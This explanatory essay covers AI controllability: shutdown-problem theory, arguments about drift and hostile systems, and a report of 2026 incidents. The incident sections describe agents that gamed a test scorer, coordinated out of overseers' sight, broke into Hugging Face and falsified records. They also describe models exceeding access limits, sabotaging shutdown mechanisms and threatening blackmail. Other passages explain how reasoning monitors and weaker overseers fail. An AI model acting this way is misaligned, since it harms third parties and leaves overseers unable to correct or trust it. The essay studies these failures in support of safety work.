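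Uncertainty also helps only if it is about the right thing. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes programmers who tell a system to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The system might try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the goal.

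### Paying a machine to accept shutdown

Soares and colleagues worked on a narrower problem than corrigibility as a whole. They wanted a system that works normally until someone presses a shutdown button, then stops, along with any machines it has built. The system should neither prevent nor cause the button press.

If the reward for shutting down is too small, the system has a reason to prevent shutdown, and if it is too large, the system has a reason to cause it. Suppose the system gets a reward of 10 for normal work and 4 for shutdown, and there is an even chance that someone will press the shutdown button. Its expected reward is 7. Making sure that nobody pressed the button would raise this to 10, so the system would give up as much as 3 to do that. If the reward for shutdown is 15 instead, the system gains by getting someone to press the button, and the easiest way may be to do something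 alarming.

The reward has to match exactly what the system would otherwise have expected, and go on matching it as circumstances change. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed a method for this. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of defection. A superintelligence could simply take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong wanted to make it indifferent to the outcome. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the system receives a compensating payment if someone presses the button:

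payment = (expected value of normal work if nobody presses) − (expected value of shutting down if someone does).

Such a system provably shuts down when someone presses the button and will not give up anything to change the chance of a press. But the design has two serious faults. One is that the compensation covers every loss from shutdown, so the system loses nothing if its creations ignore the button. If it writes software for construction machinery, it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop on command.

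The other fault is that the system can gain by "managing the news". Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of normal work without a press is 10, and the reward added for a press raises the value of a press to 10 as well. The system now expects 10 whichever way the coin lands, so it builds the arm. A system that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button.

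Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was "wide-open" and that a solution might have to abandon the idea of a machine that maximises a single measure of value. They ruled out some designs but didn't claim that every design would fail.

### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Three theorems in the philosopher Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) cover a wider class of systems. They concern agents that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The theorems are about what an agent does, so they apply whether or not it really has beliefs and wants.

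According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers the outcome in which nobody presses the button will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers the outcome in which somebody does will try to cause it. Most of the theorem's six conditions describe minimally sensible choice, such as thinking one step ahead and preferring a higher chance of an outcome the agent likes better. The condition most open to doubt is that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Developers could try to train an agent to dislike tampering, but Thornley replies that nobody can yet confirm that such a dislike is general and strong enough to rely on.

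The first theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second shows why a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts. It can run for a short time or a long time and find between 0 and 5 facts in either case, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. For runs of the same length, it prefers more facts. Suppose the agent has no preference between finding 4 facts in a short run and 3 in a long one. It prefers 5 in a short run to 4 in a short run, so it must also prefer 5 in a short run to 3 in a long one. Thornley uses this reasoning to show that the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, so in at least 30 it would rather run for one length of time than the other.

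The third theorem addresses whether the time and effort of tampering would deter an agent. A useful agent has to be somewhat patient, so it will sometimes give up one fact now to find several later. Thornley proves that such an agent will in some cases also accept a loss now to prevent or cause a button press later, and that more patient agents will accept bigger losses.

The second and third theorems assume that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone who can't choose between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician is unlikely to choose medicine because the hospital offers another £10 a year, though £10 would be enough if they were exactly indifferent. Thornley proposes building agents whose preferences have this kind of gap between runs of different lengths.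 Such an agent would prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length, but no improvement to a long run would make it prefer that run to a short one.

According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained small agents to behave this way. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. After training, they chose almost at random between short and long games, and collected nearly as many coins as possible in either case.

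Thorstad objects that this sacrifices too much reward. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, an ordinary agent always postpones shutdown and gets 100, while an agent that chooses at random averages 50.5. Some loss is intended in this game, because the agent gives up coins by not resisting shutdown. But an agent with no preference between stopping early and continuing may also abandon useful work when nobody has asked it to stop.

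*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, proposes a system whose final goal is to be shut down and which people reward with shutdown for doing useful work. If it escaped their control, it would shut itself down. Soares and colleagues had already raised the worry that such a system could threaten or harm people to make them shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it looks.

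### From resisting shutdown to catastrophe

Thorstad argues that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments show that an agent that prefers to keep running would keep running while it destroyed civilisation. Staying switched on helps with most goals, but an agent may have several goals, and one of them may be to respect people's wishes. A catastrophe would also frustrate many of the goals an agent might have.

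Thorstad's main example is a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when its owner says to. Thornley's theorems describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to stop can change those preferences, partly because it gives the agent evidence about its plan. Suppose an agent thinks its plan has a 1 per cent chance of a disaster worth −1,000 and is otherwise worth 20. The average value is 9.8, so the agent wants to continue. If an urgent request to stop raises its estimate of that chance to 10 per cent, the average falls to −82 and it wants to stop.

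This works only if the agent regards the disaster as bad and believes that the person knows something it doesn't. The system that drugs people to satisfy them doesn't meet the first condition, and a superintelligence that knows far more than its operators might not meet the second. So the disagreement is about whether training is likely to produce a system that cares enough about people to listen when they object.

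Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár try to answer this question with a counting argument. They consider a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it can shut down or move among states it never encountered in training. If a set of rewards makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state that the agent could keep returning to would make a patient enough agent prefer to keep running. With nine such states, at most about one in ten sets of rewards favours shutdown. If training is equally likely to produce any of the sets that fit its data, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

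Thorstad rejects that last assumption. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will not steal an albino snake just because they have never seen one, and today's AI systems also apply what they have learned to new situations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about what it will do with the values it has. These objections succeed against the counting argument, but they don't show that training gives systems the right values.

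### Drift over centuries

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who has written up much of Landry's reasoning, argue that control would eventually fail even if the first systems had good aims. Their argument concerns machinery that learns and doesn't need people to maintain it, because it runs its own mines, factories and power stations.

Such machinery has physical needs. Making chips requires extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals, and hardware can work in places where people can't live. The machinery also changes as it learns and replaces its parts. Some changes will happen to alter the surroundings in ways that help the changed parts last or multiply, so those parts will become more common. This can happen without planning, just as dinosaurs evolved feathers without planning to. Landry and Ellen conclude that the machinery will, over time, make the Earth suitable for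 machines and lethal to people.

The machinery might have instructions to prevent this. To follow them, it would have to detect and model its effects on the world, compare them with what people need, and correct them. In *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, Ellen replies to a reader that a finite set of components could never completely measure and model the machinery's far more numerous interactions with the outside world. Some harmful effects would therefore go uncorrected, and selection would build on them.

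Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits* defines the "long term" as forever in theory and more than a thousand years in practice, so a system could be safe for centuries without contradicting the argument.

The main objection is that pressure towards an outcome doesn't make the outcome inevitable. Selection needs variation that the machinery passes on, and designers can suppress variation in ways that nature can't. Suppose the machinery keeps three copies of an instruction, compares them every week and restores any copy that differs from the other two. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted in a given week, the chance that two are corrupted in the same week is about 3 in a trillion, which adds up to about 1 in 6 million over a thousand years.

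Landry and Ellen could answer that accurate copying preserves the instructions but does nothing about the side effects of following them. That is true, but as with the reservoir, control means keeping certain outcomes within limits, which may not require modeling every side effect. Ellen defines safety as keeping conditions on Earth within the range that humans need, and people can already measure temperature, oxygen and many poisons, though an unknown poison could still go undetected. Landry and Ellen have identified a real pressure that designers would have to resist for as long as the machinery existed, but they haven't proved that the designers must fail.

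### Which conclusions need a hostile system?

Here, a hostile system is one whose aims conflict with people's and that works to defeat their attempts to stop it, whether or not it hates anyone. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread or avoid cleanup.

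| Conclusion | What the system has to be like |
|---|---|
| People lose a contest for control | Hostile, and able to overcome its constraints |
| People keep only nominal control because the system is too fast | Much faster than they are, with any aims |
| Competition makes people hand over decisions | Useful, with any aims |
| A controller with few responses can't hold every outcome fixed | Varied in its effects, with any aims |
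| A machine overrides people who make mistakes | Devoted to their interests, and surer of itself than of them |
| An agent tampers with its shutdown button | Bothered about which outcome it gets, though not necessarily opposed to people |
| Machinery makes the Earth uninhabitable | Self-sustaining and subject to selection, with any aims |

Only the contest argument requires the system to be hostile from the start. A system can begin resisting shutdown without being hostile, but if it keeps resisting people who are determined to stop it, it has become hostile in Carlsmith's sense.

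Precautions that are likely to work on a system that is merely too fast may fail on a hostile one. Operators can run a fast system more slowly or make it wait for approval, and nothing in the system works against them. They can also test these precautions beforehand and expect much the same results later. A hostile system may behave well during the test and look for a gap that its operators overlooked.

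## What have present AI systems shown about keeping and losing control?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where people share AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI later let outside researchers read the agents' messages and written reasoning, so the case is unusually well documented.

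### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each one received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to work alone and without the internet. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't allow a break-in.

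Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some 95 per cent of these were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without some of its usual safeguards.

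The agents' apparent motive was to pass the test. They soon worked out the flags by a shortcut, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so even without the attack, the agents could have received full marks for the flags they already had.

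Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task. Of 533 that were already active on the message board when the attack began to spread rapidly, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in, apparently because they expected it to help the group. A few refused. The agents had some grasp of what their developer would object to, but they usually pursued their narrow goal anyway. This failure differs from that of the robot that resists being switched off because it has coffee to fetch.

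### What people noticed, and when

The first warning came about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it give these dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity. They advise that the test need not stop. |
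| 4–7 July | The agents' activity causes an outage. OpenAI repairs the system, which also erases the message board, and restarts testing. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which then locks them out. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the test and connect its agents with the break-in. |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI locks away the model's weights and stops all training and use of it. |
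| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family of models. |

Most of the attack was over before OpenAI knew about it. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. Agents kept working their way into OpenAI's own research systems for almost another week, and gained administrator access to part of them on the day of the final alert.

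A kill-switch bill followed the incident, but OpenAI already had the power to stop the test. Its staff did not understand what they were seeing, and the people who handled the July outage did not know how much the messages mattered. This is Wiener's old worry about an operator who has a working switch but doesn't know when to use it. Erasing the message board also left the underlying problem in place. The research model had gone through training while the earlier board existed, and within two days of the repair its copies had built another.

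OpenAI arguably lost control for several weeks under the EU Code's definition, because it could not reliably direct its agents. But it was able to stop them, so this was not a loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's stricter definition.

### Would stronger safeguards have prevented it?

OpenAI had run the test with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It had built monitors that read a model's written reasoning and raise an alarm, but had not connected them to this test. OpenAI now estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get.

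These figures suggest that better precautions would have helped a great deal, though the figures are OpenAI's own, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess its safeguards. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small at this scale. If one agent in 50 would attack without the extra safeguards, 20,000 agents would include 400 attackers, and a hundredfold reduction would still leave four. In July, a single agent's discovery helped hundreds of others.

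The estimate for the monitors depends on agents continuing to reason openly, as they did in July. At least a fifth of the agents whose records the investigators studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent falsified parts of it in small trials. But they were trying to deceive the automated scorer in every case Wijk and colleagues saw, and they showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. Monitoring would be less reliable against a system that disguised its reasoning.

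Seetharaman reported on 1 September that OpenAI had paused much of its model development for two weeks after the incident. The company now requires this kind of monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they must pause the activity.

### Claude on other people's systems

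Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed its own records and found smaller failures of a similar kind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet, so at first it was following its instructions on real systems instead of simulated ones.

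CyberScoop reported that the models in the first three cases responded differently to signs that the target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live and kept attacking. Claude Mythos 5 noticed the signs but reasoned itself back into believing it was in a simulation. An unreleased model, the newest of the three, stopped. The last result is encouraging, but it comes from one model on one occasion. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic told them.

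Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed a batch of tests that also had internet access. The fourth incident dated from January 2026 but was discovered only in August. A wider search of about 481 million records then found no other cases as serious. Because that search deliberately included many records from settings where Claude may never have had the chance to cause such an incident, the results don't imply a failure rate of four in 481 million.

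Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own hacking tests, most of them by Mythos 5. Careless testing at one company therefore can't fully explain such behaviour.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added cases from everyday internal use as well as tests. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, accessed restricted data, and bypassed limits on its own web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the hacking incidents.

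*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic nevertheless cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. This is capability control in Bostrom's sense, and it has the drawback he described. A model without live internet access can't submit a real form by mistake, but the developer also learns less about how it would behave with that access, which many users will want to give it.

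### A release that people stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had fallen short of its safety standard (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks they set, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

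This counts against the prediction that competition will always push companies into weakening their safeguards. OpenAI ran the tests, believed the results and gave up a valuable product. But it did so voluntarily and by its own standard, so the case shows that a company can stop but provides little evidence of how often companies will.

A company can also lose control of a model it withholds from customers. The model behind most of the July attack was never going to be released, and it did its damage from inside the company. OpenAI has since moved one safeguard earlier. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the model before the one it shelved, describes an alignment test that can block a model even from internal use, although a model that behaved well only during the test would still pass.

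### Do models let people shut them down?

Thornley's theorems establish when an agent would gain by avoiding shutdown, and a few experiments have tested whether real models try to. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models simple tasks in an environment where a shutdown mechanism could interrupt the work. Several leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the mechanism, even when instructed not to interfere with it. In some versions of the experiment, the sabotage rate reached 97 per cent.

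The rate varied widely with the wording, such as how clearly the instructions told the model to allow shutdown. A settled wish to survive is therefore a poor explanation, and an aim to finish the task, like the coffee robot's, is a better one. That gives an operator little reassurance, because obedience that depends on phrasing falls well short of the certainty that Carey and Everitt require.

In earlier experiments by Anthropic, models threatened to blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. A 2026 post on the company's Alignment Science blog reports substantial progress on those tests, but it also describes newer failures, such as an agent altering records and another hiding a change to some code. Developers can evidently reduce a known fault through training. It is harder to establish whether that makes a model more willing to accept shutdown in situations no test covers.

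The July incident offers a little evidence from outside the laboratory. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, some noted that their credentials had stopped working and decided to wait, and one told the others not to bother trying. But they were losing access to a tool, and it is unclear whether any of them knew that people were trying to stop them.

### Weaker models supervising stronger ones

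People can't read everything that thousands of agents write, so developers increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems. Engels, Baek and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), measured how well this works when the supervisor is the weaker of the two. They treated supervision as a game between an overseer and a system trying to get past it, and gave each player an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. If the overseer's rating in a particular game is *d* points lower, its chance of winning is

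1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

The overseer has a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equal opponent, 24 per cent when it is 200 rating points behind, 9 per cent at 400 and 1 per cent at 800. But a player's rating in one game need not match its general ability. Engels and colleagues found that skill at a game rises roughly in a straight line with general ability over a middle range. Below that range a model plays very poorly, and above it more ability hardly helps. This relationship is different for the overseer and its opponent, so some games favour the overseer.

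They then studied chains, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to check the next. Suppose a game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage against an opponent of equal ability, and the target is 400 points more able. Checking the target directly succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76 per cent of the time, so both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With four steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 52 per cent, because each extra step is another chance to fail.

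For a target 400 points above the first overseer, they estimated these success rates:

| Game | Chance that supervision succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw planted in computer code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger targets. If supervising a superintelligence were like these games, it would very probably fail. But the range from 9 to 52 per cent shows that success depends heavily on the task, and developers can choose tasks and rules that favour the overseer. They can also slow the stronger system down, give the overseer many attempts or let it inspect the other's reasoning. However, a real supervisor, unlike a player in a game, may not know that it has an opponent or what counts as winning. Nobody knows what rating a superintelligence would have, so any figure for one lies far outside the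 data.

The investigation of the July incident shows what such supervision is like in practice. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to hand much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule out that it had. They say they could not have done the investigation in the time available without the model.

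### From today's systems to a superintelligence

The record supports one premise of the present-methods version of the claim, that today's training does not reliably produce systems that stay within the limits their developers set. It also suggests how training can make this problem worse. OpenAI found that complicated cheating and unauthorised messages between agents became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. Some of the cheating earned rewards, so the training reinforced it.

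The claim that people would fail to control a superintelligence trained in this way goes further than the evidence, because the worst failures happened under weak safeguards and don't show that strong ones would fail. Defenders of the claim can answer that it concerns real people under pressure, and that in the July incident a leading company left its existing monitors disconnected and restarted the test after seeing warnings. That reply is fair if the claim is about what companies will do. The incident is weaker evidence about what present methods can achieve, because connecting an existing monitor requires no scientific advance.

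Recovery from these systems also does not show that people would recover from a stronger one. OpenAI's agents were pursuing a test score, their reasoning was visible, they interfered with one another, and OpenAI could still find and contain the models. Each of these facts helped, and possibly none would hold for a superintelligence. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra a month later were another warning, and people acted on it. But the pessimistic reading is still possible, because a system good enough at hiding its aims would give no warning.

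On balance, the record makes the present-methods version of the claim more credible than argument alone did, but it comes nowhere near establishing the form in *AGI Ruin*, in which failure is almost certain. Better evidence should come from the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in 2026. If break-ins like July's continue even with every agent monitored and isolated, weak safeguards will no longer explain them. If they become rare while the models grow much more capable, the claim will depend more on the prediction that superintelligence will behave differently from all earlier systems.

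## Is controlling the hardware the same as controlling the software?

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its agents and locked away their model's weights, but days later it found a related version that still needed to be shut down. An operator can stop a machine without knowing where every copy of a program is, and neither stopping machines nor tracking copies changes what the program does when it runs.

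Control over AI consists of at least four separate powers. A government might license every advanced chip in the country and post an official at the main power switch of the single data centre where a superintelligence runs. But there might still be no reliable way to change the system's aims, and a contractor might have taken a copy of the weights home.

| Power | How people exercise it | Does this government have it? |
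|---|---|---|
| Deciding who gets chips and electricity | Export licences, permits, grid connections | Yes |
| Stopping machines that are running | Switching off servers, cutting the power | Yes, at this site |
| Deciding what the program does | Training, instructions, filters on its output | No |
| Deciding where copies of it exist | Security, deletion, laws on sharing | No |

The government can halt this system but can't direct what it does. If the system is designing a drug, officials can let it finish or cut the power, but they can't make it design a safer drug. If the contractor did take a copy, cutting the power won't stop that copy.

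### Why chips are easier to control than programs

The usual case for governing AI through its hardware comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They gave four reasons why governments can regulate compute more easily than data, algorithms or finished models:

- Compute is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large building with a heavy supply of power and cooling.
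- It is excludable, because whoever has a chip can stop other people from using it.
- It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and measure how fast they calculate.
- Very few firms can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

Sastry and colleagues rated trained models low for detectability and quantifiability, and only medium for excludability. If one company is using a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use that chip, but a million people can each use a copy of the same model file. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the encryption algorithm RSA.

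Most of this account still holds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that ASML is still the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC fabricates almost all of those chips, and three firms make the fast memory those chips need. China has a partly separate supply, but it is small so far. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's Horinger site, which uses Ascend chips, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

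The biggest sites have also become much harder to hide as they have grown. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers whose power use reached dozens of megawatts. Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that by November 2026 the site that Anthropic and Amazon run at New Carlisle had a capacity of 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, the largest in September, had 946 megawatts. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

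Legislators often target hardware because it is easier to find than software. The British bill on superintelligence treats compute as a regulated resource. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. This would limit future compute, but it wouldn't change what existing models do.

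### Before training, after training and after release

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A 10-gigabit-per-second link can send it in about 13 minutes. Six accelerators (chips specialised for AI) with 192 gigabytes of memory each can hold the whole model, with about 150 gigabytes left over for the calculations. A server of that size draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so New Carlisle has enough power for about 100,000 of them.

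Training the same model takes far more hardware than running it. Suppose training requires 10²⁷ operations and each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A site with 100,000 chips would need 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, and would draw at least 100 megawatts throughout. The six accelerators that can run the finished model would need about 5,300 years to train it.

Before training, people who control the hardware largely decide whether the model will exist, because a developer can't train it without the chips.

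Once training is over, the developer may have the only copy of the model and can stop it by shutting down its own machines. But a thief needs only the model's file and a small server to run it. The developer can slow a theft by limiting outgoing traffic. At 10 megabits a second, the file would take more than nine days to transfer, though the same line could carry about 200 answers a second, each a thousand words long. This limit would help against hackers and against a system trying to copy itself, as long as somebody was monitoring the line. It would not stop an employee from carrying the file out on a one-terabyte drive.

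Once a model's weights are released or leaked, nobody can recall them. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) notes that a language model Meta had shared with academic researchers leaked within a week. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model, and a little retraining can undo the developer's safety measures. Sastry and colleagues concluded that rules on AI use could not prevent the worst harms by themselves, because finding every computer that runs a copy is extremely difficult. Governments can still limit how many copies run at once, because a thousand copies of the trillion-weight model need a thousand servers and about 10 megawatts of power.

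### How cheaper training erodes a limit on compute

A limit on compute works only while dangerous systems need a lot of it, and the amount needed to reach any given level of ability keeps falling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates for language models, which imply that the amount halves every six to eight months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that it halves about every two months. A reader objected that MIRI's result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used a huge amount of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

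Suppose a training run needs a 100-megawatt site today. If the compute it needs halves every eight months, a 10-megawatt site could do the same job in about 27 months. At MIRI's rate, it could do so in about seven months. Better chips would shorten both periods. The 10-megawatt threshold matters because Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites may fail to pick out data centres smaller than that.

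By contrast, the compute used to train the most advanced models is growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If that continues, the first developer to reach superintelligence will probably need an enormous site that is easy to find, but later developers may not. A fixed limit on compute could therefore delay the first superintelligence without preventing later ones, unless governments kept lowering it. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, or therefore where the limit should start.

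### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

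The bill deals with AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of compute to develop, at US cloud prices. A company would have to comply if it runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. A company that meets these tests would have to maintain the ability to:

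- stop the system from running
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down entirely

The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. It would have to consider a graduated scheme, in which a company facing a less serious risk might slow the system down, give it less compute or disable one of its abilities. A company could also move operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version.

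If the department determined that a serious incident had occurred, it could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. Serious incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, concealment from a monitor, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The company could appeal, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and disobeying could cost it up to $20 million a day.

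Nearly all of these measures would strengthen the power to halt a system. Disabling one ability is the closest the bill comes to steering one. The bill would also do little for people who don't know they need to act. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted only about three days.

The bill might not have applied to that attack. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and as Broadband Breakfast points out, the attack began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that agents inside another company's computers were no longer part of a structured test, but the text doesn't settle the matter.

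According to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu said that the bill as written would also not affect models with published weights. He called them "a difficult problem", because people can download such a model and change it however they like. A company also can't shut down a stolen copy running on somebody else's servers. In addition, a new company could train a very dangerous system before it had earned its first $500 million. The department would review the definitions every year and could close that last gap, but new definitions wouldn't enable a company to shut down a stolen copy.

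### Safeguards built into chips

Governments could require manufacturers to build controls into chips. A chip might stop working unless an authority periodically renews its licence. It might also need approval from several parties before joining a large training run, report its location, or shut down on a remote command.

Another proposal is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. During training, these groups repeatedly combine their adjustments to the model's weights. If a trillion adjustments of two bytes each have to cross a 10-gigabit-per-second link after every step, each exchange takes about 27 minutes, and 100,000 steps take about five years. A finished model needs fast connections only among the few chips that hold it. Slow links between those small groups would therefore obstruct large training runs but still let people use existing models. *An International Agreement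 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) includes limits of this kind in a draft treaty.

Developers could respond by combining adjustments less often. Doing so once every 100 steps would cut the five years to about 19 days, if the model still learned properly. Chips designed only to run models have a similar weakness. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that today's versions would prevent training, because people could probably adapt them easily. Millions of chips already in use may also lack whatever safeguard a new law requires.

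Even if these controls worked perfectly, they would regulate only how much a chip calculates, where, and with whose permission, so someone could use the same licensed chips to design a vaccine or a poison.

### Hardware that runs only proven code

Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to govern what programs do as well. Their proposal has three steps:

1. A neural network learns how to do a task.
2. AI systems turn what it has learned into ordinary program code, along with a proof that the code meets a specification chosen by people.
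3. The chip checks the proof and refuses to run the code if the proof is missing or wrong.

The AI systems may write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks them. That program can be very simple; one existing checker is only 300 lines long. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the final code to be a neural network, because the inner workings of language models look too messy for easy proofs. Sensors in the hardware would detect tampering and erase the secret keys the hardware needs. Similar hardware would guard drones, chip factories and machines that make DNA.

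If this worked everywhere, the location of copies would matter much less, because a stolen model without a proof would not run. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI systems could produce verified code for 82 per cent of test problems in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Translating everything a large language model has learned into such code is a far bigger task, and Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that this may require an AI system as capable as a person.

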